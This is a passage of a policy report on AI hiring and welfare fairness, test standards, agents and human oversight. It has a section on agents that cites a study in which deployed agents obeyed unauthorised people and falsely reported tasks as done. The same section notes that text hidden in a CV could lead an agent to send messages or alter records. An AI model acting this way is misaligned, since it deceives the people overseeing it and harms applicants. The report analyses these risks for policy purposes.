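The underlying law remains in place. Congress wrote liability for unjustified unequal effects, known as disparate impact, into the Civil Rights Act in 1991, and a Justice Department opinion does not bind the courts. The four-fifths rule, by contrast, has always been guidance, because the relevant part of the Act lets the EEOC make binding rules only on procedure, recordkeeping and reporting. The Supreme Court could change more than the agencies can. Law360's *Employment Authority* describes a disparate-impact case on its way there that may affect employment law.

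If the EEOC completes the rescission, a rejected applicant could still sue, but the agency would no longer endorse the best-known threshold for deciding when a gap deserves attention. Employers and their software vendors would have to rely more on significance tests and on what individual courts have accepted.

### Two fair results that conflict

The four-fifths rule compares how often a system selects people from each group. It does not measure how often the system is wrong about them. A standard could regulate errors instead, but different ways of comparing errors between groups can give conflicting results.

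A system that flags possibly incorrect benefit claims might handle 1,000 claims from each of two groups. If 200 claims in group A and 100 in group B are incorrect, the base rates, or shares of incorrect claims, are 20% and 10%. A designer could aim for equal error rates, so that people with correct claims face the same risk of a wrongful flag in both groups, or for equally reliable flags, so that a flag is equally likely to be right in both groups.

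| | Group A | Group B with equal error rates | Group B with equally reliable flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect claims | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Incorrect claims that the system flags | 160 (80%) | 80 (80%) | 80 (80%) |
| Correct claims that it wrongly flags | 80 of 800 (10%) | 90 of 900 (10%) | 40 of 900 (4.4%) |
| Share of all flags that are right | 160 of 240 (67%) | 80 of 170 (47%) | 80 of 120 (67%) |

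In the middle column, honest claimants in both groups have a 10% risk of being wrongly flagged, but fewer than half of the flags in group B are correct. In the last column, flags are equally reliable in both groups, but an honest claimant in group A is more than twice as likely to face a wrongful investigation as one in group B.

Better engineering cannot remove this conflict unless it makes the predictions perfect. Alexandra Chouldechova, in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017), derived the relationship that produces it:

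Wrongful flag rate = [base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)] × [(1 − reliability) ÷ reliability] × detection rate

Reliability here is the share of flags that are right, and the detection rate is the share of incorrect claims that the system catches. If two groups have the same reliability and detection rate but different base rates, their wrongful flag rates must differ. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for risk scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). They showed that the only exceptions are equal base rates and perfect prediction, and that a score can nearly meet all the fairness conditions only if one of those exceptions nearly holds.

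The base rates may be misleading. Officials know about an incorrect claim only if somebody investigated it, so a group they investigated more often in the past will seem to make more mistakes. A system whose flags are equally reliable for each group could then repeat the old pattern and still look fair by that measure.

A standard on bias must therefore choose a measure for each use or leave the choice open. Requiring equal error rates protects honest people in the group with the higher base rate, but makes flags less reliable in the other group. If the standard lets providers choose among several measures, a provider can calculate them all and report one that its product passes. For benefit fraud, there is a good case for comparing wrongful flag rates, because investigations burden people who did nothing wrong. Choosing that measure is a judgement about whose interests matter most, and measurement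 experts have no special authority to make it.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to make such judgements openly. Eileen Guo, Gabriel Geiger and Justin-Casimir Braun reported on the attempt in *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (2025), after the city gave them access to versions of its model, Smart Check. The model was meant to pick out welfare applications to investigate for possible errors or fraud. The city hoped to investigate fewer people wrongly and to find more of the applications that had problems.

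The design avoided many faults of the Dutch childcare benefits model. Smart Check scored applications on 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets and earlier benefit claims. The developers left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. They chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that shows how much each characteristic adds to a score, and trained it on about 3,400 past investigations. The city tested for bias, hired the consultancy Deloitte to review the work, and consulted its Participation Council, an advisory body of benefit recipients and their advocates, which opposed the project.

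Early tests showed that the model wrongly flagged people with a migrant background more often than others. The developers reduced the gap by giving some past cases in the training data more weight and others less. In 2023 the city ran a pilot on real applications, and the model was biased again, this time wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often. It also flagged more applications than caseworkers did, without being better at finding the ones with problems. The city dropped the project in November 2023, after spending about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

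Part of the reversal could be chance, since a short pilot produces few wrongful flags in any one group. But the pilot also tested whether a correction that worked on past cases would hold for new applicants, which the earlier checks could not do. The system could have passed a standard that required only tests on historical data.

Amsterdam followed much of what experts recommend, but it still had to decide for itself what result was good enough. Because it had stated its aims beforehand, it could tell that the pilot had missed them, though no standard required it to stop. Under prEN 18228, another city could set looser criteria, get the same results and keep the system.

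### Who should set the limit

Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt set out three options for European standards bodies in *Three pathways for standardisation and ethical disclosure by default under the European Union Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). The bodies could answer the moral questions themselves, look for an existing consensus and write it down, or require providers to publish enough information for others to decide.

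The practical argument for standards bodies is that they have the technical experts and a procedure for revising figures. Galisai (2026) proposes that general standards prescribe the process and the evidence, while separate profiles for each sector add thresholds and acceptance criteria. A profile for recruitment could then set a minimum ratio that would make no sense for medical imaging. These profiles would fill the gap that prEN 18228 leaves, but a committee would still have to agree on the thresholds.

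Many critics think standards bodies should not decide how much harm is acceptable. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, asks the EU in *For a standardisation governance act* (2024) to rule out standards that define ethical values or fundamental rights. The Ada Lovelace Institute found in *Inclusive AI governance* (2023) that neither the Act nor its standards were likely to settle the political questions the Act raises, and that most of the experts it consulted saw prohibitive barriers to meaningful participation by civil society. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt add that consensus standards can create a false sense of safety, because they leave the difficult choices to developers while appearing to settle them. Their criticism applies fairly well to prEN 18228.

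Critics of JTC 21 would prefer that a legislature decide, and a later government would find it hard to undo that decision quietly. But lawmakers would need to set different figures for acceptable harm in hiring, credit, benefits and other uses, and revise them as measurement improves, which they seldom have time to do.

Regulators can act faster and learn from complaints. Fraser and Bello y Villarino want them to issue detailed guidance on acceptable risk or take part in judging it, with meaningful input from the people affected. The four-fifths rule shows that agencies can produce a usable number and keep it for decades. Its current troubles show the weakness of this route, since an agency can adopt or withdraw such a figure without a vote in Congress.

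Providers currently decide how much harm is acceptable. The chapter *The European Union's AI Act* criticises the Act for delegating critical regulatory tasks to them without adequate oversight or ways for people to obtain redress. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt would limit this discretion through "ethical disclosure by default". Standards would require a minimum set of tests, documentation and public reports, so that people with a legitimate say in a particular place could judge the results. In the hiring example, both vendors would have to publish their selection ratios and error rates, and an employer, a works council or a journalist could see that Vendor B accepts 60%.

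Disclosure is the easiest of these options to introduce, but it doesn't guarantee applicants any minimum protection, and an employer may not mind that a system favours men. In Amsterdam, the Participation Council had enough information to object to the pilot but could not stop it.

A better arrangement would combine public reporting with a threshold that a legislature sets for each main use. A provider whose system fell below the threshold would have to justify the gap to a regulator before release, and the regulator could refuse to allow the release. Like the four-fifths rule, the threshold would not have to be exactly right, because it would only determine which providers had to justify a gap. Standards bodies could then concentrate on how to measure the gap, which is closer to their expertise, and a provider could no longer pass by setting itself an easy target.

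## Test methods, general-purpose models and agents

A limit on the gap between men and women protects applicants only if testers measure it the same way. A test method must specify in advance the population that the test cases represent, the conditions under which the system runs, the measure used to score its outputs, the sample size and the pass mark.

Article 15 of the AI Act requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness, which leaves all five open. The vendor of the applicant-ranking system could choose either of these tests:

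| | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Past applicants to one existing customer | Applicants for the employer's own vacancy, including people returning from a career break |
| Conditions | Tidy CVs in one format | CVs as people really send them, with scans and spelling mistakes |
| Measure | Percentage of recruiters' past decisions that the system reproduces | Percentages of men and of women who reach the top 10% |
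| Sample size | 200 applications | 2,000 applications |
| Pass mark | 85% | Women's percentage at least 90% of men's |

If recruiters shortlisted 10% of past applicants, a program that rejected everybody would pass the easy test by matching 90% of their decisions. The hard test needs a larger sample because chance can easily produce or hide a shortlisting gap in a small one. An employer would need about 1,760 applications, half of them from women, to have an 80% chance of detecting a statistically significant gap if the true rates were 12% and 8%, as in the hiring example.

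### Why robustness depends on the use

Robustness is roughly the ability to keep performing well when conditions change. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, argue that no system is robust in general. A tester first has to decide which aspect of performance should stay stable and which disturbances the system should withstand.

Two image classifiers that detect disease were tested for different risks. One looks for kidney cancer in tissue slides. Someone might tamper with the images, so its testers attacked it with six methods at three strengths each. The other looks for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays. Its testers were mainly worried about a change of population, so they trained it on X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on American ones. Both groups used the same measure of how well a classifier separates positive from negative cases, but passing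 one test would be weak evidence that a classifier can handle the other risk.

ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, the only robustness document that Europe had adopted by 2025, is an overview of methods for neural networks and does not cover other kinds of AI. Tamponi and colleagues suggest adding standards for particular fields beneath the general ones, plus a repository where providers could propose new tests between revisions. The Commission's request allows this, since it calls for at least a range of technical options for providers to choose from. But every extra standard needs drafters, who are already scarce, and providers might fill the repository with tests that their own products pass, so the standards bodies would have to check what goes in.

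### How many trials are enough

Suppose the vendor wants to know whether an applicant's sex affects the ranking. In each trial it takes the CV of a shortlisted man, changes only the name to a woman's, and counts a failure if the applicant drops off the shortlist. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

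p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

| Independent trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

After 300 trials without a failure, the vendor can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. At a 1% failure rate, a benefits agency that handles a million claims a year could wrong 10,000 people a year, so it might need 30,000 trials instead.

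A rule that allows no failures can also reject good products. A system that fails 0.1% of the time, a tenth of the 1% limit, would still fail a 300-trial test about 26% of the time. If the standard allowed one failure in 473 trials, the bound would still be 1%, but the same system would fail the test only about 8% of the time.

These figures depend on the trials being independent. If the vendor makes 300 trials by giving 30 CVs ten different names each, and the name makes no difference to the result, it effectively has 30 trials and a bound of 9.5%. Retesting also makes a lucky pass more likely. A version with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing 300 trials, so a vendor that tries ten such versions has about a 40% chance that at least one passes. A test method should therefore require vendors to report every attempt.

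The bound applies only to the population, conditions and software version in the test, so it may not hold when any of these change. Suppose a fifth of next year's applicants come from a group that the test left out, and the failure rate for them is 10%. The overall rate could then reach 2.8%, even if the vendor calculated its 1% bound correctly. Applicants also change their behaviour, for instance by having AI write their CVs, and nobody can sample next year's CVs in advance, so the vendor can only keep testing after release.

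### What current benchmarks measure

Many products that read text now use a language model. Companies usually compare these models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule.

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed how researchers build benchmarks. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, filtered them by keyword and with a language model, and had 29 experts make the final selection and code the remaining 445. Only 16.0% of these papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53.4% gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to measure. Most papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

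The reviewers' judgements were somewhat uncertain. The team reviewed a sample of 46 papers twice, and agreement was 0.524 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The review covers papers only up to 2024, so practice may have improved since.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 56 benchmarks by running 53 models on them. It excluded eight that barely separated the models or gave results too sensitive to formatting. Two benchmarks that both measure bias should rank the models in roughly the same order. But for safety topics such as bias and refusing harmful requests, the correlation between rankings from benchmarks on the same topic was often weak, and sometimes zero or negative. Two benchmarks tended to agree more if they shared a scoring format than if they shared a topic.

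A typical question in BBQ, a widely used bias benchmark, mentions a man and a woman and asks which of them has some trait, when the text doesn't provide enough information to tell. A prejudiced model may pick the man, but so may a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that models' accuracy rankings on BBQ correlated more strongly with their rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with their rankings on other bias benchmarks. The average correlation was higher by 0.15, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.07 to 0.23. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model.

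Bias may be several different things, and good tests of different things need not agree, so weak agreement between the benchmarks doesn't prove that they are bad. Either way, a good score on a general bias benchmark is little evidence of how the ranking vendor's product treats women who apply for a customer service job.

Weak statistics in AI benchmarks are easier to fix than a poor choice of what to measure. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) used 22 language models and three benchmarks to demonstrate a method that often estimates uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. The method could help a buyer judge whether one model really outperforms another on a benchmark, but not whether the benchmark measures the right thing.

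Tests for a specific use also have problems. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), a US civil rights group, tested whether language models steer home buyers towards particular areas by race. NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), which 17 other groups signed, reports that people checking the raw data found invented content and faulty prompts that the automatic scoring had missed. The scoring relied on a second language model, and NFHA warns that the test will stop working if the supplier withdraws that model.

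### Models without a single purpose

The AI Act and its draft standards start from a system's intended purpose, the use for which the provider designs and documents it. The purpose determines which harms the provider looks for, whom the data should represent and what the tests should cover. A general-purpose model has no single intended use. *AI Agents Under EU Law* points out that software built in the same way can screen CVs, which makes it high-risk, or summarise meeting notes, which at most brings some transparency duties. The model's supplier can't test shortlisting for every job that someone might use the model to fill.

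Responsibility therefore spreads along a supply chain. The model's supplier must document the model for companies that build on it. The ranking vendor must obtain that documentation and allow for the model's known limits in its own risk management. To test the finished system well, the vendor needs the supplier's knowledge of the model and hiring results from the employer that uses the system.

An employer can also become a provider without intending to. If its recruiters use a general chatbot to rank CVs, the employer may have turned a low-risk system into a high-risk one, and under Article 25 whoever does that takes on the provider's duties. A company that sells a general AI platform can exclude hiring in its terms and block it technically, or design the platform for the strictest use it can foresee. Changing the underlying model is less likely to shift responsibility. Under the Commission's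 non-binding guidelines, a company that retrains a model becomes a model provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training's computing power. A vendor that adapts a large model to hiring records would rarely use nearly that much.

### When the vendor's model is replaced

Suppose the ranking vendor rents its language model from another company, which announces that it will withdraw that version in three months. The vendor switches to the successor. The new model ranks applicants better on average, but the number of women in the top 40 drops from 16 to 14. A woman's chance of being shortlisted falls from 67% of a man's to 54%.

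The vendor ran its 300 clean trials on the old model, so they give no valid bound for the new one. The supplier may report a higher BBQ score for the new model, but that could simply mean the model reasons better. Even with its lenient minimum of 60%, Vendor B would detect the drop to 54% if it repeated the test. EN 18286 requires providers to control changes, but no standard cited so far in the Official Journal specifies which tests to repeat after a change of model.

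The law also leaves room for argument about when a system needs a new conformity assessment. It requires one after a "substantial modification", a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. The ranking vendor assesses itself, so it makes the first judgement on whether a fall from 67% to 54% affects compliance. A silent update, in which the supplier changes the model but keeps its name, would be worse because the vendor might not know that the model had changed.

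A test standard could deal with much of this by requiring vendors to record the exact model version, obtain notice of changes by contract, and run a fixed set of applications through every new version before release. Vendors would also have to replace some of those applications regularly, or their developers would end up tuning the product to the test. These requirements could be set without agreement on how large a gap is acceptable.

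### What agents add

An AI agent plans a series of steps and carries them out with other software, without a person approving each one. A recruitment agent might read the CVs, rank the applicants, hold a first interview by chat, book further interviews through the recruiter's calendar and email everyone else a rejection.

An agent that takes more steps has more chances to make an error. If it takes 20 steps for each applicant and each step has an independent 1% chance of error, it will make at least one error for about 18% of applicants. Later steps may correct some of these errors and make others worse. Testing each step separately therefore isn't enough, and a trial should run from the arrival of the CV to the final email.

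When a model can use tools, its wrong outputs can become actions. In the ranking system, text that an applicant hides in a CV can at worst distort the ranking. An agent that follows the hidden text could also send messages or change other applicants' records. *AI Agents Under EU Law* argues that an instruction such as "do not delete files" is not a security control, since the model may not follow it. The software around the model has to make the action impossible. For example, an agent that only summarises emails should not have access to the functions that send or delete them.

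Human oversight is harder when an AI agent can act on its own. A recruiter can correct a ranking of applicants before anyone acts on it, but when an agent sends rejection emails, applicants have already received them by the time the recruiter reviews the log. Requiring approval before the emails go out would fix this, but would use up some of the time the agent was supposed to save. Reviewers also can't safely rely on an agent's own reports. *AI Agents Under EU Law* cites a study in which researchers attacked deployed agents to find their weaknesses. Some agents obeyed people who had no authority over them, and some reported tasks as complete when the state of the system showed otherwise. The paper also cites a 2025 index of 30 agent products, in which fewer than 10% of developers reported an external safety evaluation.

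The draft EU standards partly cover agents. In the January 2026 working versions, the risk-management draft required providers to consider how autonomously a system operates, and the cybersecurity draft discussed limits on what an agent may access. But neither the AI Act nor the drafts treat agents as a separate category. Recent classifications of attacks on agents appeared too late for the cybersecurity draft, although it has since gone to public enquiry and may have changed. It is unclear how far an agent's behaviour can drift in use before the change counts as a substantial modification. *AI Agents Under EU Law* concludes that high-risk agents cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if nobody can trace such drift.

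International texts have similar gaps. ISO/IEC 42005, the guidance on impact assessments, has no method for finding everyone affected when one agent passes work to others. If a recruitment agent passes a background check to a second agent, and that agent confuses an applicant with someone else, the other person may not appear in any assessment.

### US drafts on testing and agents

NIST has several relevant voluntary projects under way. Its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a first draft from January 2026, covers how to choose benchmarks, run them and report the results. NIST took comments until 31 March. The draft could help a vendor run a sounder test, but NFHA and its co-signatories object that it gives too little guidance on testing for discrimination. They want evaluators in fields such as housing and employment to check for both unequal treatment and unequal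 outcomes, and to have recommended steps to take if they find harm.

Two other documents, one on documentation and one on testing, belong to NIST's "zero drafts" project, in which the agency writes a thorough first version of a standard and then hands it to a standards body. The documentation draft is further along. Amironesei and Dunietz (2026), in *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*, propose a common format for describing models and datasets, and ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026) gives a 16 September deadline for comments. Such public documentation could help an applicant's lawyer or a journalist learn what a developer knew about a model's limits. The testing draft was still an outline at the end of July 2026. According to NIST, it will offer a general framework built on requirements that each organisation defines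 and "will not focus on specific TEVV methods" (testing, evaluation, verification and validation). It will therefore leave the pass mark, and probably the other four choices, to the organisation.

NIST is also testing models itself. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a programme that tests models on data they have not seen, starting with models that handle both images and text. Hidden data makes it harder for a model to score well from memory, but the programme does not evaluate the hiring or benefits systems that companies build on the models.

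The newest testing draft, from 24 November 2026, is NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), open for comments until 22 February. "SI" is short for "super intelligence", the term NIST now uses for AI, and "uplift" usually means how much better people perform a task with AI than without it. Measuring this has little bearing on whether a system treats applicants fairly.

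NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), launched in February, supports industry-led standards and common protocols for agents, and research on their security and identity. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continues a NIST series on how agents prove who they are and what they may do. NIST is also taking comments until 18 December on a draft about attacks against AI systems, including agents (NIST, 2026). This work would help employers, who want their recruitment agents to resist attacks and stay within their permissions. But the initiative's stated aim is for agents to work securely on behalf of their users, who do not include rejected applicants, and a perfectly secure agent could still reject too many women.

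A network of public institutes from nine countries and the EU completed its first guidance on evaluation in July 2026 (AI Security Institute, *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, 2026). The guidance (NAAIMES, 2026) does not cover how to build a test, how to interpret its results, adversarial testing or agents. The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework for advanced models in August 2026. It had not published the framework or its measures when Wang (2026) reported on it in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, so outsiders could not tell what a model has to achieve.

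### International testing standards and the EU code of practice

Several ISO and IEC texts could support a test of the ranking system. The table gives their status as Tamponi and colleagues recorded it in 2025 and as *AI Agents Under EU Law* recorded it in April 2026.

| Text | Subject | Recorded status | Possible benefit to applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 24029-3 | Robustness to attacks and to changed data | Planned (2025) | Tests with unusual or manipulated CVs |
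| ISO/IEC 23282 | Evaluating software that processes language | Draft (2026) | Common measures for software that reads CVs |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Security threats to AI | Final draft registered in March 2026 | Rankings that are harder to manipulate |
| ISO/IEC 42105 | Human oversight | Draft, with a ballot from November 2025 | Recruiters who are better able to catch mistakes |

The texts on security and oversight only give guidance. The oversight draft is written for a person who reviews separate outputs from one system, which doesn't fit a group of agents that pass work to each other. The testing texts could be more useful, because a common measure would let an employer compare two vendors even without a pass mark.

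The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, helps suppliers meet their duties under the Act, which include documentation and respect for copyright. Suppliers of models with "systemic risk", the most powerful ones, must also test their own models, including by attacking them, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft or misuse. Systemic risk can include harm to fundamental rights if the harm is widespread enough, so discrimination that one model caused at thousands of employers might qualify.

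The code still applies at the model level. It doesn't set a minimum for women's chances of being shortlisted, and it gives a rejected applicant no way to challenge the result. Its main value in the hiring example is the documentation the ranking vendor receives, which may warn of known weaknesses and help the vendor decide what to test.

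## Safeguards at the organisation that uses the system

Even a well-tested ranking system can harm applicants if the employer uses it badly. The employer chooses the cut-off, the time a recruiter has for each application, and whether anyone reads the applications below the top 40. The European standards described so far barely cover these choices. CEN's *prEN 18286*, the enquiry draft of the quality-management standard, is meant to help providers meet their duties. CEN also wrote its drafts on logging and human oversight mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service.

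The standards mostly support Articles 9 to 15 of the Act, which regulate the system. The employer's own duties are in Articles 26 and 27, and the Commission has not requested a standard for them.

### The employer's duties under Article 26

Article 26 covers private and public deployers of high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 26* reproduces the text. From December 2027, an employer with a ranking system will have these main duties:

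| Duty | In the hiring example | What the employer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the instructions for use | Rank people only for the kinds of job the vendor describes | How to organise this |
| Assign human oversight | Choose a recruiter with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | How much of each is necessary |
| Control input data | Check that the data it supplies are relevant and representative | What to check |
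| Monitor the system | Watch the results and, if the system may present a risk, suspend it and inform the vendor and the authority | Which results to watch, and how often |
| Keep logs | Store those it controls for at least six months | Whether to keep them longer |
| Inform people | Tell applicants that they are subject to the system | When and in what words |

An authority can easily check the last two duties by asking for the logs and the notice. Oversight is harder to judge. Article 26 lets deployers organise their own resources when they carry out the oversight measures the provider has indicated. If the provider's manual recommends only that a recruiter review the results, an employer that has a trained recruiter read the top 40 results could plausibly argue that it has complied.

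The July 2026 amendment did not change these duties, but it weakened a more general one. Providers and deployers must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, though the European Parliament and Council added that these organisations need not guarantee any particular level of understanding. Article 26 still sets the stricter requirement that people who oversee high-risk systems be competent.

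Article 86 separately gives people a right to an explanation if a deployer relies on a high-risk system for a decision that significantly harms them. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A rejected applicant could use this right to learn that the ranking decided the outcome, but may not learn how other applicants fared, which they would usually need to know for a discrimination claim.

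There is still little official guidance on these duties. A Commission text on IPEX, a site where EU parliaments exchange documents, lists guidelines on deployers' obligations among those in preparation. Spain's AI supervisor has already published a guide to human oversight (AESIA, 2025), which offers practical recommendations until harmonised standards are ready.

### The fundamental-rights impact assessment

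*Article 27* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires some deployers to study how their use of a system could affect people's rights before they start using it. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and those who use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. A city council that uses AI software to hire for an ordinary customer service job must therefore do the study, but a private employer using the same software for the same job is exempt.

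The council would have to describe how it will use the ranking, for how long and how often, and which groups the ranking is likely to affect. It would also have to set out the specific risks to those groups, its arrangements for human oversight, and what it will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. It would have to send the results to the market surveillance authority and update them when circumstances change. It would not need the authority's approval to go ahead, and Article 27 sets no level of risk at which the council must drop the plan.

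On 16 November 2026, the European Commission published a draft questionnaire for fundamental rights impact assessments. According to the Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, the draft follows the structure of Article 27 and comes with a notice explaining who must do an assessment and when. The Commission is accepting comments until 15 January 2027, and some deployers will try the draft on their own systems. Deployers will have to use the final version.

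CECU's *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025), from a Spanish consumer federation, objects that the assessment is a self-assessment with few procedural requirements beyond submitting a completed template. The July amendment lets deployers refer to, or copy from, the data protection impact assessment that they may already have done. *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), from the digital rights network EDRi, warns that this could become a shortcut that narrows the Article 27 assessment to data protection risks. The effect depends on how thorough the data protection assessment was. EU data protection law asks for an assessment of risks to people's "rights and freedoms", so a thorough one would already cover discrimination, but one that dealt only with data security and storage periods would miss a gap between men and women in the ranking.

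A council that wants to start before the template is final can choose among several unofficial aids. ECNL's *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, written with the Danish Institute for Human Rights, takes public authorities through five phases. The Catalan data protection authority, APDCAT, has released a free program that rates four risk indicators for each right affected, as Rijo (2026) reports in *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) gives EU-funded researchers a method that other organisations could adapt. These aids help an organisation find and rate risks, but the organisation still decides which ratings are acceptable.

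### Canada's four impact levels

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making comes closer to a list of required safeguards. The Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that sets rules for the federal administration, issued it in 2019. A department must complete a questionnaire of about 100 questions, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, and publish the results before it uses a system. The score places the system at one of four levels, each covering a quarter of the scale, and the level determines the safeguards. In the 2019 text the main ones were:

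| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely effect on people | Little or none | Moderate and short-term | High and hard to reverse | Very high and irreversible |
| Peer review | None | At least one expert source | At least one expert source | At least two expert sources, or publication in a peer-reviewed journal |
| Notice | None | On the service's website | Published description of how the system works | Same as Level III |
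| Human involvement | Not required | Not required | A person makes the final decision | Same as Level III |
| Explanation | General, for common results | On request after a refusal | With every refusal | Same as Level III |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board |

In 2023 the Treasury Board extended the directive to internal services, which include federal hiring, and required departments to publish their peer reviews or a summary of them.

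The Canadian directive specifies which uses it applies to and which safeguards each use needs, which are two of the five questions a safeguard standard should cover. A Canadian official can look up what a Level III system requires, but a European employer has no equivalent to consult. The weak point is the score that determines the level, because the department answers the scoring questions itself. Good answers on planned safeguards can also reduce the score by 15%. A system that starts at 55% would then fall from Level III to Level II, and the department would no longer need a person to make the final decision. When a person does make the final decision, the directive sets no minimum for how many wrong recommendations they have to catch.

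### Minimum practices for US federal agencies

The US government's equivalent is memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sent to federal agencies on 3 April 2025. It covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. An agency that used AI to choose whom to interview would probably fall within this definition. It would have to:

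- test the system before use, in conditions like those it will meet
- complete an impact assessment, with a review by someone who did not develop the system
- monitor performance and harmful effects
- train the people who operate the system
- provide suitable human oversight and a way to intervene
- offer affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate
- ask users and the public for feedback

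These seven practices do not include telling people that AI played a part. The 2024 memorandum that M-25-21 replaced did require agencies to notify people whom an AI-supported decision had harmed. A person who doesn't know about the system may still appeal the decision, but is unlikely to question the ranking behind it.

Agencies had a year, until 3 April 2026, to document that they had put the practices in place. They must stop using a high-impact system that does not comply, with two exceptions. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular system after finding in writing that the practice would increase risks to safety or rights overall, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The agency must report waivers to OMB and publish a summary with its reasons. Small, time-limited pilots can also be exempt if the chief AI officer certifies and tracks them.

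Agencies then published compliance plans in the autumn of 2025 and new inventories of their AI uses in early 2026. The inventories mark high-impact uses and record whether the agency has tested the system, assessed its impact and set up an appeal process. Outsiders can use them to spot missing safeguards. But agencies fill in the entries themselves, and a perfunctory impact assessment looks much the same in an inventory as a careful one.

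Both documents are instructions from a government to its own administration, and no legislature has extended them to anyone else, so neither binds a private employer. They can affect a software vendor indirectly, since a department that needs test results will ask for them in its contracts. Canada's government proposed a law for private companies, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, but the bill died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025.

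### Whether human oversight catches errors

All these regimes rely on people to notice when a system is wrong. Ben Green examined that assumption in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), a review of 41 policies from governments and other bodies. Some policies restricted fully automated decisions, some stressed that officials keep their discretion, and others required the human's part to be "meaningful". Green compared the policies with experimental research and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect. They struggle to judge how good an algorithm is, often follow it when it is wrong, and sometimes override it when it is right.

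The EU's Joint Research Centre later ran an experiment on hiring and lending, reported in Gaudeul and colleagues' *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025). The researchers recruited about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, the people whom an employer or bank would appoint as overseers. Some received recommendations from an AI system that discriminated, and others from one that the researchers had designed to be fair. The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. In later interviews and workshops, participants often put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

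Wilson and colleagues reported a stronger effect in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025). They had 528 people choose candidates for 16 occupations with the help of simulated AI recommendations. Without AI, or with an unbiased system, participants selected white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the system strongly favoured one group, participants favoured the same group in up to 90% of cases. The participants were members of the public doing an online task, so working recruiters with more at stake might do better, though the Joint Research Centre's results give little reason to expect a large improvement.

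Medical trials can measure reliance more precisely because researchers know the correct diagnosis. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, about 80% of the readings were correct at every level of experience. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to about 20% among inexperienced radiologists and 45% among very experienced ones.

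Training may not be enough either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan. All of them had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half were randomly assigned to see error-free advice from a language model, and the other half saw advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases. Diagnostic accuracy was about 85% in the first group and 73% in the second. The trial was small. It did not compare trained with untrained doctors, so the training may have prevented some errors, but it did not prevent all of them.

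Field data are rarer. Poland used a system to sort unemployed people into three groups that determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result but did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases. This shows that a legal power to override may change few decisions in a busy office, but it does not by itself show that oversight failed, since a perfect reviewer would also rarely overrule a system that was nearly always right.

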